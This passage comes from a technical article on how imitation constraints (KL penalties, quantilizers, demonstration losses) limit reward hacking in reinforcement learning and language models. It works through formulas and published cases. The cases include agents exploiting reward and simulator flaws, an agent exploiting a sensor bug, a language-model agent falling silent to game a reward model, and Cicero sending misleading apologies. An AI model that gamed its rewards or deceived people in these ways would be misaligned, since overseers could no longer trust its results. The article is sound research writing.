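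The formula does not include true reward, so at every λ, the third action would keep the same probability even if it were a new technique with a true reward of 5. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related limit for language models trained on automatic pass/fail checks. No method that uses only the training record and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also risking fewer correct ones. They note that this limit also applies to regularization, and they propose auditing some of the accepted answers to add information about the true reward.

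The table assumes that training reaches the optimum. A real agent must first find the exploit by chance, which takes about a thousand tries at a reference probability of 0.001.

The formula covers a single choice, but if the environment responds predictably, it also applies to whole attempts at a longer task, with r as the total reward and π₀ as the probability of the whole sequence. The required λ can then be much larger, because an exploit's reward can add up over many steps. For example, an exploit might begin with a move that has a one-in-a-thousand probability under π₀ and give an extra reward of 0.25. If it gives that reward once, any λ above 0.036 keeps it less likely than ordinary behavior. If it gives that reward at each of 100 steps after the one unlikely move, λ has to exceed 3.6.

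### The same weight with the divergence reversed

Most of the game and driving systems use KL(π₀‖π), and the best policy then has a different form:

π(a) = λ · π₀(a) / (μ − r(a))

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the exploit's probability is 2% at λ = 4, 48% at λ = 2 and 74% at λ = 1. Under KL(π‖π₀) it was 0.7% at λ = 2 and 4.5% at λ = 1.

Under KL(π₀‖π), an exploit being rare in the reference policy provides little protection, because the penalty depends almost entirely on how much ordinary behavior the agent gives up. If the exploit's reference probability were one in a million, the agent would still choose it 74% of the time at λ = 1, compared with about 0.005% under KL(π‖π₀).

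A constraint of strength λ guarantees that every action keeps at least λ/(R + λ) of its reference probability, where R is the range of the proxy rewards. With R = 4 and λ = 1, that is one fifth. But an agent can keep a fifth of its reference behavior and still spend the rest of its time on an exploit.

### The quantilizer bound

A quantilizer has a simpler limit. An action in the best fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by proxy reward, becomes 1/q times as likely, and one outside it drops to zero, so no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. Let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative, and let Q be the quantilizer's probabilities. Then

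Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a)

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution, even if its designers don't know what the cost is. The limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, proved this bound in a 2016 paper. She also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

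| q | Ordinary | Skilled | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 20.0% | 0.2% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 2.30 | 1.70 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The hidden cost here is the gap between proxy and true reward, which is 6 for the exploit and 0 for the rest. The expected cost is 0.006 under the reference policy and 0.06 under the quantilizer with q = 0.1, exactly ten times as much.

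In this example, the quantilizer earns a much higher true reward than the KL penalty at the same exploit rate. At λ = 1, the KL penalty allows the exploit 4.5% of the time and gives a true reward of 1.13. A quantilizer that allows the exploit equally often takes the skilled action the rest of the time, for a true reward of 1.87. Both make the exploit about 45 times more likely, but the KL penalty makes the skilled action only 2.2 times more likely, while the quantilizer makes it almost 10 times more likely. The example favors the quantilizer, though, because the skilled action fills the top tenth of the distribution almost exactly.

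The KL(π‖π₀) penalty has a comparable bound if proxy rewards lie within a range of width R. Because Z is at least e^(lowest reward/λ), no action can become more than e^(R/λ) times as likely as under π₀. At λ = 0.5 in the example, this factor is 2,981, so the bound gives no protection against an action that starts with a probability of one in a thousand.

Both bounds are relative to the reference policy, so if the demonstrators flipped the brick 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could flip it half the time. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The Lego arm makes 150 choices per attempt. If it quantilized each one separately with a mild q of 0.9, a particular sequence of actions could become 7 million times more likely.

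### Re-anchoring to the latest policy

The bounds also assume that the reference policy stays fixed. Suppose an engineer trains a quantilizer with q = 0.1, makes the result the new reference policy, and repeats. Each round allows a tenfold increase in the exploit's probability, so three rounds allow a factor of 1,000. In the example, every round satisfies its own bound, but the exploit's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%, and true reward falls from 1.97 after the first round to 1.70 after the second and −1 after the third.

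The protection from the KL penalty erodes in the same way. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/λ) again, so k rounds produce the same policy as a single round with weight λ/k. With the imitation weight λ fixed at 2, the exploit's probability is 0.7% after one round, 4.5% after two, 64.5% after four and 99.9% after eight.

Some of the methods above re-anchor, though no one describes them that way. SCAPE's robots switch to imitating their own past actions once they do well enough, and QF3's buffer gradually fills with the agent's own improved actions. The practice is also spreading in language models. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that recent recipes for models that use tools drop the KL penalty toward a reference model and instead limit how far training moves from the policy that generated the latest samples. This can keep training stable, but it doesn't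 limit total drift. Lambert reports that in tests of one such recipe, TMax, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the developers set it to zero.

However, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that periodically resetting the reference model improved results on a summarization task. They suggest that resets steer training toward flat regions, where small changes to the network barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. This result can be consistent with the calculation above, which gives the optimum but leaves out the path training takes to it. A few resets may help while the reward model is still accurate, but the multiplication still applies to any exploit that training can reach.

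### What happens with actions nobody demonstrated

So far, every action has had some reference probability. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what can be guaranteed when some actions have none. In Carey's robust reward problem, the true reward is the explicit reward U, which the agent receives, plus an implicit reward I, which the designers never wrote down. The agent also gets demonstrations from a distribution D. The demonstrations are k-adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k, so the designers can leave things out of the reward as long as the demonstrators don't often do what the designers forgot to forbid.

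In the three-action example, the implicit reward I is 0 for the ordinary and skilled actions and −6 for the exploit. Its average over the demonstrations is −0.006, so the demonstrations are k-adequate with k = 0.006. When the implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. For q = 0.1, this lower bound is 2.03 − 0.06 = 1.97, which matches the table. No strategy that makes some action 1/q times as likely as people do can have a better worst case.

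By Theorem 6b, if a strategy gives any probability to an action that D never takes, its true reward has no lower limit. The proof sets the implicit reward of that action to −m and of all others to 0. The demonstrations never include the action, so they remain k-adequate however large m is, while the agent's expected loss grows with m. In the camera example, no person ever held a brick up to the lens, so the recordings don't show whether doing so would be harmless or disastrous.

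Carey applies this to two earlier methods, deep Q-learning from demonstrations and the Q-filter of Nair and colleagues. Neither was meant to handle errors in the reward, and Carey concludes that they "can incur arbitrarily severe losses" if people use them for that. This worst-case result assumes that whatever the agent chooses has the worst possible hidden reward, whereas most undemonstrated actions in real tasks do little harm. Still, it shows that neither method's design is enough on its own to make it a safeguard.

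The theorem does not apply to a KL(π‖π₀) penalty if π₀ is the demonstrators' true distribution, because the penalty is then infinite for a policy that takes actions with zero probability under π₀. In practice π₀ is a neural network that gives every action some probability, and the objection from Cohen and colleagues, below, applies to this case.

The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the implicit reward having an upper limit. Suppose people sometimes do unrecorded good, such as braking for a pedestrian when the reward only counts arrival times. A quantilizer that samples from the fastest drives would drop that habit. If implicit rewards can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization, and never from anything in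 between. (In Carey's own experiments, quantilizers beat plain optimizers even where no guarantee applied.)

### Deterministic robot controllers

Many robot controllers, including those that Nair and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained, are deterministic, meaning that they output one exact action in a given state, such as a speed of 12 cm per second. People's speeds vary continuously, so the probability that a person moves at exactly that speed is zero. Carey points out that Theorem 6b then applies to every deterministic policy of this kind, including one that picks the action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation.

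The imitation weight λ does not limit how much more often than people the agent chooses a narrow range of speeds. Suppose people's speeds follow a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 4, the agent in the earlier speed example settles at 12. People move within a band 0.01 wide around 12 about once in 1,850 attempts, and the agent does so every time, or about 1,850 times as often. For a band 0.0001 wide, the ratio is about 185,000, and it grows without limit as the band narrows. The same is true of an agent with an enormous λ that always moves at exactly 10.

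If half the demonstrators steer left around a post and half steer right, a deterministic policy trained with a squared cloning loss learns the average and drives into the post. Raising the constraint strength λ makes this more likely.

A natural assumption is that hidden costs usually change smoothly, so 12.00 cm per second is unlikely to be a disaster if 12.01 is fine. Under that assumption, the weight does provide protection. If changing the speed by 1 cm per second can add at most L to the hidden cost, the agent's extra cost over the person's is at most L times the difference between their speeds, which is 10L/(1 + λ) in this example. The assumption fails at sharp boundaries, such as the speed at which a tower topples. The bound also covers only one action at a time, and small deviations can add up, as they did in the diabetes simulator.

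A policy with some randomness can use a KL penalty instead. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty amounts to adding two terms to the reward at every step, λ · log π₀, which rewards matching the reference policy, and −λ · log π, which rewards staying random. If the reference policy is optimal for some original task under matching assumptions, the resulting policy is the best compromise between that task and the new reward.

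Their experiments show that the protection depends heavily on the assumptions. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk was given an extra reward for moving sideways, with a KL penalty meant to preserve the walking. Its reward on the original task fell from 4,581 to 369, while the sideways reward rose from 294 to 3,651. The combined reward also fell, from 4,875 to 4,019, although results varied a lot between runs. With separately tuned weights for the two terms, the combined reward was 5,568, but the reward on the original task was still only 1,341.

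### When rare errors in the reward are enormous

The e^(R/λ) bound requires rewards with a limited range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards without this limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the error is heavy-tailed, large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

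For a heavy-tailed proxy reward, there is always a policy with an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like. Such a policy shifts a small amount of probability onto extreme outcomes, for example by raising the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to 10/t. The table compares the resulting KL divergence when the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^(−t) (light-tailed).

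| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

The strategy raises the average reward by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and by 10 in the light-tailed case, whatever the threshold. The imitation penalty stays near 10 in the light-tailed case but disappears in the heavy-tailed case, so no imitation weight is large enough to rule out the strategy there.

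The agent in the last row behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so its true reward stays about where it started. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the proxy reward is enormous but the true reward is no better than before training. The outcome would be worse only if the rare extreme outputs also did serious harm.

To see how far this applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language models and found rewards that looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score. An agent that used the best result 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search all possible text, though, and they note that heavy tails are common elsewhere, such as in financial returns. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem, but a trading agent with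 such a reward would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. They also stress that although these policies exist, training will not necessarily find them.

Kwa and colleagues also describe a case for lowering the weight. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so removing the constraint would be right. But independence is a strong condition. It fails in the worked example, where the action with the largest error also has the worst true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice too. Weaker conditions that sound sufficient often aren't. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet selecting for a high proxy reward still yields no gain in true reward in the limit.

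Other divergences may work better than KL when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that under a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed proxy, true reward first rose with proxy reward and then fell. The relationship was steadier with higher-order Rényi divergences, which more heavily penalize large increases in the probability of a few actions. KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1. At infinite order, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action becomes more likely, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits.

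### When the reference policy is itself a guess

In the tables above, the reference policy gave the exploit its correct probability. A cloned policy only estimates what people do, and Cohen and colleagues argue that the difference between this estimate and people's actual behavior weakens the constraint even if the KL divergence stays small.

KL divergences do not add up the way distances do. Suppose a person never tips the brick over, but the clone gives tipping a probability of 0.001. An agent that copies the clone exactly has a divergence of zero from the clone and an infinite divergence from the person. This can happen because training makes the person's behavior likely under the clone, but doesn't prevent the clone from also giving some probability to things the person would never do.

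Their main theorem shows that this problem is worse for a very capable imitator. An ideal predictor considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrations and favors short ones. One program imitates people faithfully. Another does the same until some event that has never happened before, then maximizes the reward. The demonstrations fit both programs equally well because they don't include the event, so the predictor must give the second program some probability, which depends only on how much longer it is than the first. If the switch takes 30 extra bits of code, that probability is about one in a billion. An agent that follows the second program incurs a one-time KL divergence of about 21 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) and can then pursue near-maximal reward indefinitely.

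More demonstrations add little protection, because they rule out only events that have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral. Their agent plays a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments) and earns reward when the student's replies sound positive. The unmodified model plays the student and also serves as the reference policy. They first tried a constant KL penalty, but the reward outweighed it whenever the agent found a good enough strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning anything. So they gave the agent a fixed total KL budget for the whole conversation.

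With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the reward model scored its empty replies as neutral (0.5). Most of the divergence from the unmodified model came in the first few replies, since silence is easy to predict once both sides have fallen silent. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the unmodified model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

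A divergence budget of 10 nats can turn a behavior with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student by giving empty replies, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues advise engineers to watch the total divergence over an episode, because the average per token can look small even when a one-time divergence has permanently changed the agent's behavior.

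The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that no one can build, and the experiment confirms only part of the argument. The silent-teacher experiment shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, inhuman habit with little penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the highest-reward strategies tend to be simple, which the theorem requires. They also call the result bad but not catastrophic.

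They do not recommend replacing KL with another measure of distance. Under a limit on total variation, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, only the actions with the highest expected proxy reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfect. A KL limit at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the reference policy never takes it.

One proposed fix is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, so a limit on the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit applied to the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining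 probability. Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator yet, and it would need people available to help.

### What release takes away

As the weight λ on a KL(π‖π₀) penalty goes to zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest proxy reward among those to which the reference policy π₀ gives nonzero probability. A neural network gives nearly every action nonzero probability, so a neural reference policy excludes almost nothing.

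How much protection an engineer gives up therefore depends on which constraint was in place, as the table shows for a fixed reference policy and proxy rewards with range R.

| Constraint | Limit while it is on | What it never limited |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π₀) with weight λ | No action more than e^(R/λ) times likelier | Exploits that the reference policy already makes fairly likely |
| KL(π₀‖π) with weight λ | Every action keeps at least λ/(R + λ) of its reference probability | Rare exploits |
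| Quantilizer with fraction q | No action more than 1/q times likelier | Harm from dropping useful habits |
| Squared cloning loss, deterministic policy | Distance from the recorded action, in recorded states | How much likelier any one action becomes |

Annealing a squared cloning loss on a robot removes a pull toward human behavior that may have been useful in practice but never guaranteed protection against exploits. Annealing a KL(π‖π₀) penalty removes a real numerical limit, though that limit may already have been too loose. An engineer can estimate whether it was by checking if λ is smaller than R / log(1/p), where R is the total reward an exploit could earn in one attempt and p is the exploit's probability under the reference policy.

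Removing the constraint also doesn't always send the agent straight to the maximum reward. Lambert cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning, even without a penalty, tends to find high-reward solutions fairly close to the starting policy, because the agent learns only from its own attempts. This may delay or prevent an exploit, but the size of the effect depends on how the agent explores during training, and no formula in this section predicts it.

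## Agents that surpassed their demonstrators by exploiting a flaw

Some agents have found exploits despite learning from human demonstrations, though one well-known example is not actually an exploit. In the clearest cases, the demonstrations constrained the agent weakly, or only in states that a person had visited.

### A sensor that stayed on

In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called R2D3 on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. In most tasks the only reward is a large apple, and collecting it ends the attempt. Object shapes, colors and positions change from one attempt to the next, so the agent can't succeed by replaying recorded actions. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of each task.

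In the Wall Sensor Stack task, the agent starts in a small room with two blocks and a sensor on the wall. The door to the apple stays open only while a block touches the sensor, so the agent can't hold a block there and also walk through the door. The intended solution, which all the demonstrators used, is to stack the blocks so that one rests against the sensor. R2D3 learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after contact ended, so it could collect the apple without stacking the blocks.

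This exploit could not have been detected from the reward, because the apple is worth the same either way. The demonstrators averaged 8.6 points, a success rate of about 86% if the apple is worth 10. R2D3 scored higher, which someone could mistake for skill without watching the agent play. Gulcehre and colleagues do not describe how they noticed the bug. They fixed it, trained the agent again and confirmed that it could learn to stack the blocks properly.

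This result comes from one of the five original runs on this task. That run learned quickly, but the other four earned no reward, so it is impossible to tell how often R2D3 would have exploited the bug instead of stacking.

### Why the best demo ratio was so small

R2D3 has no demonstration constraint in the strict sense, since nothing in its training penalizes it for departing from the demonstrations. It learns Q-values from two replay buffers, one with its own experience and one with the demonstrations, and applies the same learning rule to both. Each item in a training batch comes from the demonstration buffer with probability ρ, which Gulcehre and colleagues call the demo ratio. At ρ = 0 the agent learns only from its own experience.

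Lower demonstration ratios consistently did better in a comparison of four ratios on six tasks, with five runs of each. A ratio of 1/256 worked best on four tasks, including Wall Sensor Stack, and the ratio made little difference on the other two. Each batch holds 32 sequences, so at 1/256 about one batch in eight includes a demonstration.

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a higher ratio makes the agent overfit to the demonstrations and generalize worse. That is plausible, because 100 recordings cover only a tiny fraction of the possible rooms. The agent also seems to need the demonstrations mainly to find the apple in the first place. Recorded steps that end at the apple raise the Q-values of the steps before them, such as picking up a block, and the network extends those values to similar situations. In a task where the agent has to push a block onto a floor sensor, R2D3 was already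 moving blocks after 5 billion steps, long before it could reliably earn a reward. Without demonstrations, the same agent wandered at random and never earned a positive reward on any of the eight tasks.

The demonstrations probably also helped R2D3 find the bug, which an agent could not have found without picking up a block. They led it to carry a block to the sensor, where a little random variation could produce the right kind of press.

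A higher demonstration ratio (ρ) would have been a poor safeguard. The critic can learn the value of stacking from the demonstrations, but none of them contains the trick, so it learns the trick's value entirely from the agent's own attempts. Raising ρ slows that learning without making the trick less valuable. The trick may also have been worth slightly more than stacking, because with R2D3's discount factor of 0.997, reaching the apple 60 steps sooner increases the value of the reward by about 20%.

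### A permanent margin loss and Road Runner

An earlier agent, DQfD, did have a demonstration constraint. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained it on 42 Atari games. A person played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. DQfD trained on these recordings alone for 750,000 updates before it started playing.

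DQfD picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its constraint acts on the Q-values directly. In each recorded state s, where the person took action a_E, the loss is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

with a margin of 0 for the person's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the critic gives the person's action 5.0 and the best alternative 4.5. With the margin, the alternative counts as 5.3, so the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero only when the person's action leads by at least 0.8.

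Hester and colleagues never lowered the weight of this loss or deleted the recordings, but they applied the loss only to recorded steps. The agent learned from its own steps using only the reward.

Nair and colleagues worried that this kind of loss could prevent an agent from outperforming its demonstrator. But DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games, though the table of average scores supports only 13, since the agent fell 16 points short on Amidar. An agent trained only to imitate did worse than the demonstrator in every game.

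One of those 14 games was Road Runner. According to Hester and colleagues, agents typically reach superhuman scores in it through an exploit that looks very different from human play. The best demonstration scored 20,200, and the game had the smallest set of recordings, at 5,574 steps. DQfD scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps and matched it after that, with both ending at around 50,000 points.

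Hester and colleagues do not state which strategy DQfD used, so we can only infer that it used the exploit. The inference is reasonable because the two agents scored nearly the same in a game where unconstrained agents usually find the exploit. A high score alone is weak evidence of an exploit. For example, good reflexes could explain why DQfD scored almost four times as much as the best demonstration on Breakout.

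An exploit could plausibly get past the margin loss. Each game begins with up to 30 idle steps, and the agent takes a random action 1% of the time, so it soon reaches states that don't exactly match any recording. The loss pulls the agent toward human play in those states only to the extent that the network treats them as similar to recorded ones. A strategy very different from human play would also lead to screens that look less and less like the recordings.

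In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained a stronger successor, Ape-X DQfD, on the same recordings. Demonstrations made up 25% of every training batch, but the margin loss applied only to the single best episode. The table compares the agents on Road Runner and on Video Pinball, where the results were quite different.

| Player | Use of demonstrations | Road Runner | Video Pinball |
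|---|---|---|---|
| Best human demonstration | – | 20,200 | 32,420 |
| Imitation only | Copies all of them | 8,795 | 10,656 |
| DQfD's comparison agent | None | 51,688 | 101,340 |
| DQfD | Margin loss on all of them | 50,200 | 19,123 |
| Ape-X DQN | None | 222,235 | 565,163 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Margin loss on the best episode | 507,213 | 243,320 |
| Ape-X DQfD, larger network | Margin loss on the best episode | 578,807 | 922,518 |

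On Road Runner, Ape-X DQfD scored 25 times as much as the best demonstration and more than twice as much as the earlier agent without demonstrations. Pohlen and colleagues do not describe its strategy. They also changed the discount factor and the way the agent processes rewards, so the higher score may not be due to the demonstrations.

On Video Pinball, DQfD scored less than the best demonstration and about a fifth as much as the unconstrained agent. Agents can score highly in this game by nudging the table so that the ball keeps passing over a switch worth many points, but Hester and colleagues do not say whether theirs did this. If the unconstrained agent did, the demonstrations may have kept DQfD from learning the trick. They may equally have just made it worse at pinball, as they seem to have done in ordinary games like Gopher, where DQfD scored 7,810 and the unconstrained agent 12,003.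 With the larger network, however, Ape-X DQfD scored 28 times as much as the best demonstration.

The margin loss probably did little to limit Ape-X DQfD. When Pohlen and colleagues removed it in six other games but kept the demonstration data, performance barely changed. They attribute this to having applied the loss to only one recording.

### The reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms and collects keys and diamonds. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent that scored 74,500 points using one recorded demonstration that scored 71,500. They made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes.

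The method has no imitation loss. The program starts each attempt from a state in the recording, at first near the end. Once at least 20% of attempts match or beat the person's score for the rest of the game, the program moves the starting point back a little. Eventually the agent plays from the beginning without the recording.

The demonstration determines where the agent practices but not what it does there. The test for moving the starting point back uses only the score, so an agent that outscored the demonstrator by exploiting a flaw would pass as easily as one that played well. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (OpenAI, 2018), which announced the result, describes this freedom as an advantage because the agent could find solutions the demonstrator had not considered.

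Most of the trained agent's game follows the recording, but at one point it picks up a key that has reappeared and takes a different route. An early description, preserved in the copy of OpenAI's code that jperl published as *atari-reset*, attributes the key to "a flaw in the emulator". In their December 2018 paper, Salimans and Chen instead attribute the same moment of the same video to a feature of the game that they had not known about, which is that the key comes back after enough time has passed.

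The later account is the better one to rely on, since the same researchers wrote it after more work and it explains why the key returned. If it is right, the agent acted within the game's rules, and the case does not belong on a list of exploits. Salimans and Chen attribute the higher score to extra diamonds, not to the key.

The people who built the system and had played the game themselves at first mistook a legitimate move for a bug. An engineer who tightened the constraint whenever an agent did something unfamiliar would have prevented this discovery too.

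### Agents with a stronger human prior

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, many written for it by the researchers involved. Most of these systems had no demonstrations, but the exceptions include two Diplomacy agents. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on one of them, described how both played.

One such agent was Diplodocus, which plays the board game Diplomacy. It had a KL penalty toward human play, but the penalty's weight was close to zero when the agent chose its own moves. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built mostly ships and left its western border weak. This strategy failed if France attacked, but most French players saw a fleet as no threat and left Germany alone. In another game, as England, it gave up its entire homeland, recaptured it later and finished in a very strong position. Experienced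 players avoid such gambles. Dharna and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning favors a high average result, while people often give more weight to the worst case.

These strategies took advantage of how people play, not of an error in the scoring, so they count as real improvements. Zijlstra has adopted some of them. They show only that a penalty this small allows moves that experts would reject, and it could also have allowed a similarly rare exploit.

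The other agent, Cicero, plays the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in writing. Its designers matched its messages to its plans, so it generally would not lie about what it intended to do. When Cicero planned to attack an ally, every honest message would have given the plan away, so a filter for messages that hurt its position rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologized and claimed to have seen the ally's message too late, which usually worked.

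Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned this excuse from the human games it trained on. If so, the deception came from staying close to human play, and a tighter demonstration constraint would have made the excuse more likely.

The collection by Dharna and colleagues also includes the Minecraft agent of Baker and colleagues, which was trained on human data. They list it as a case of reward hacking, under the name "phantom crafting".

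### Simulator physics and motion capture

In robotics, a demonstration constraint could plausibly protect against errors in a simulator's physics, since agents readily find such errors. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which neither team had learned from human play. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer walls.

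Another example is a simulated humanoid trained to walk. An attempt normally ends when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Researchers include this limit because it saves computing time and makes learning more stable, but it also rules out any way of moving that involves lying down. When Batra and colleagues removed it, the robot fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Like demonstration constraints, the limit had both helped learning and blocked unintended behavior, and removing it revealed the second effect. The comparison is imperfect because their algorithm was designed to find as many different gaits as possible, including odd ones.

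A motion prior is a demonstration constraint that could replace such a hand-written limit. Researchers record people or animals with motion capture and train a second network to distinguish short clips of the recordings from the agent's movements. The agent receives extra reward when the network classifies its movements as recorded ones. Salimans and Chen mention that imitating recorded movement is an established technique for animating simulated characters. Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation uses the same basic idea.

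A motion prior applies in every state the agent visits, unlike DQfD's margin loss. A robot sliding on its hips would lose the prior's extra reward at every step, because no recorded walker moves that way. It would stop sliding if the lost reward outweighed the gain from moving faster. DAPG learned more natural and robust hand movements from demonstrations, which is consistent with this expectation.

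But a motion prior that scores only positions and speeds, not the forces that produce them, can miss some exploits. A robot could walk like a person while relying on friction that the real floor doesn't have. The prior also penalizes good gaits that suit the robot's body but not a human one. Measuring how well a motion prior protects against exploits would require training agents with and without it in a simulator with a known bug, and none of the work in this section made that comparison.

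A similar argument applies when the simulator is a neural network. Dharna and colleagues recount how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a network trained to imitate the game. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing, which does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such agents usually end up in situations unlike the recorded play the network was trained on. Constraining the agent toward that play should help, because the simulator is most accurate close to it.

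### Would a stronger constraint have helped?

R2D3's training had no term against the exploit, and DQfD's demonstration loss applied only to recorded states. These cases show that demonstrations used in these ways don't reliably stop an agent from finding an exploit, and in R2D3's case they probably helped the agent find it. Neither experiment included a stronger constraint, so it's unclear whether one would have worked or what its drawbacks would have been. The collection of cases is also biased, because runs in which a constraint prevented an exploit are unlikely to be reported.

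The results suggest that more imitation would have lowered performance. An agent trained to clone the demonstrators learned none of R2D3's eight tasks. On Road Runner, the imitation-only agent scored less than half as much as the best demonstration.

A KL(π‖π₀) penalty might have interfered less with R2D3's learning, and the formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the weight needed. Suppose that people stack the blocks in 86% of attempts and press the sensor in exactly the right way once in a million, and that stacking takes 260 steps and the trick 200. After discounting, the apple is worth about 4.6 points to an agent that stacks and 5.5 to one that uses the trick. At any weight above about 0.07, the best policy would then stack more often than it used the trick. A weight that small compared with the apple's value would hardly interfere with learning to stack reliably.

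This assumes a reference policy that stacks as well as people do, and no such policy existed, since the clone never learned the task. If the clone were as unlikely to stack the blocks as to trick the sensor, the penalty would be the same for both. At the same weight, the agent would then favor the trick by about 400,000 to 1, because the trick has a slightly higher value.

Road Runner would have been harder, because the exploit can keep yielding points for as long as the game lasts. Suppose the whole difference between the agent's score and the best demonstration comes from an exploit that people would use in one game out of a million. For DQfD, the difference is 30,000 points, and the weight would have to exceed about 2,200 points for the penalty to outweigh it. At that weight, an honest improvement worth 5,000 points could still become about 10 times as likely, relative to ordinary play.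 For Ape-X DQfD, the difference is 487,000 points and the weight would have to exceed about 35,000, so the same improvement would become only about 15% more likely. The game and the recordings were the same, so Ape-X DQfD would have needed a constraint 16 times as strong only because it was better at collecting points.

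## Experiments that vary the constraint under a flawed reward

In some experiments, unlike those on R2D3 and DQfD, researchers deliberately trained agents on a flawed reward at several constraint strengths and measured the true reward separately. Most kept the strength fixed for a whole run, so each setting tests one of the strengths that an annealing schedule would pass through as it loosens the constraint.

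### Quantilizers trained on human play

Besides proving worst-case theorems, Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks whose proxy rewards have a known exploit.

| Task | Human attempts | Proxy reward | True reward | What an agent trained only on the proxy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right, at every step | Reaching the finish in few steps | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
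| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Distance traveled plus time before falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

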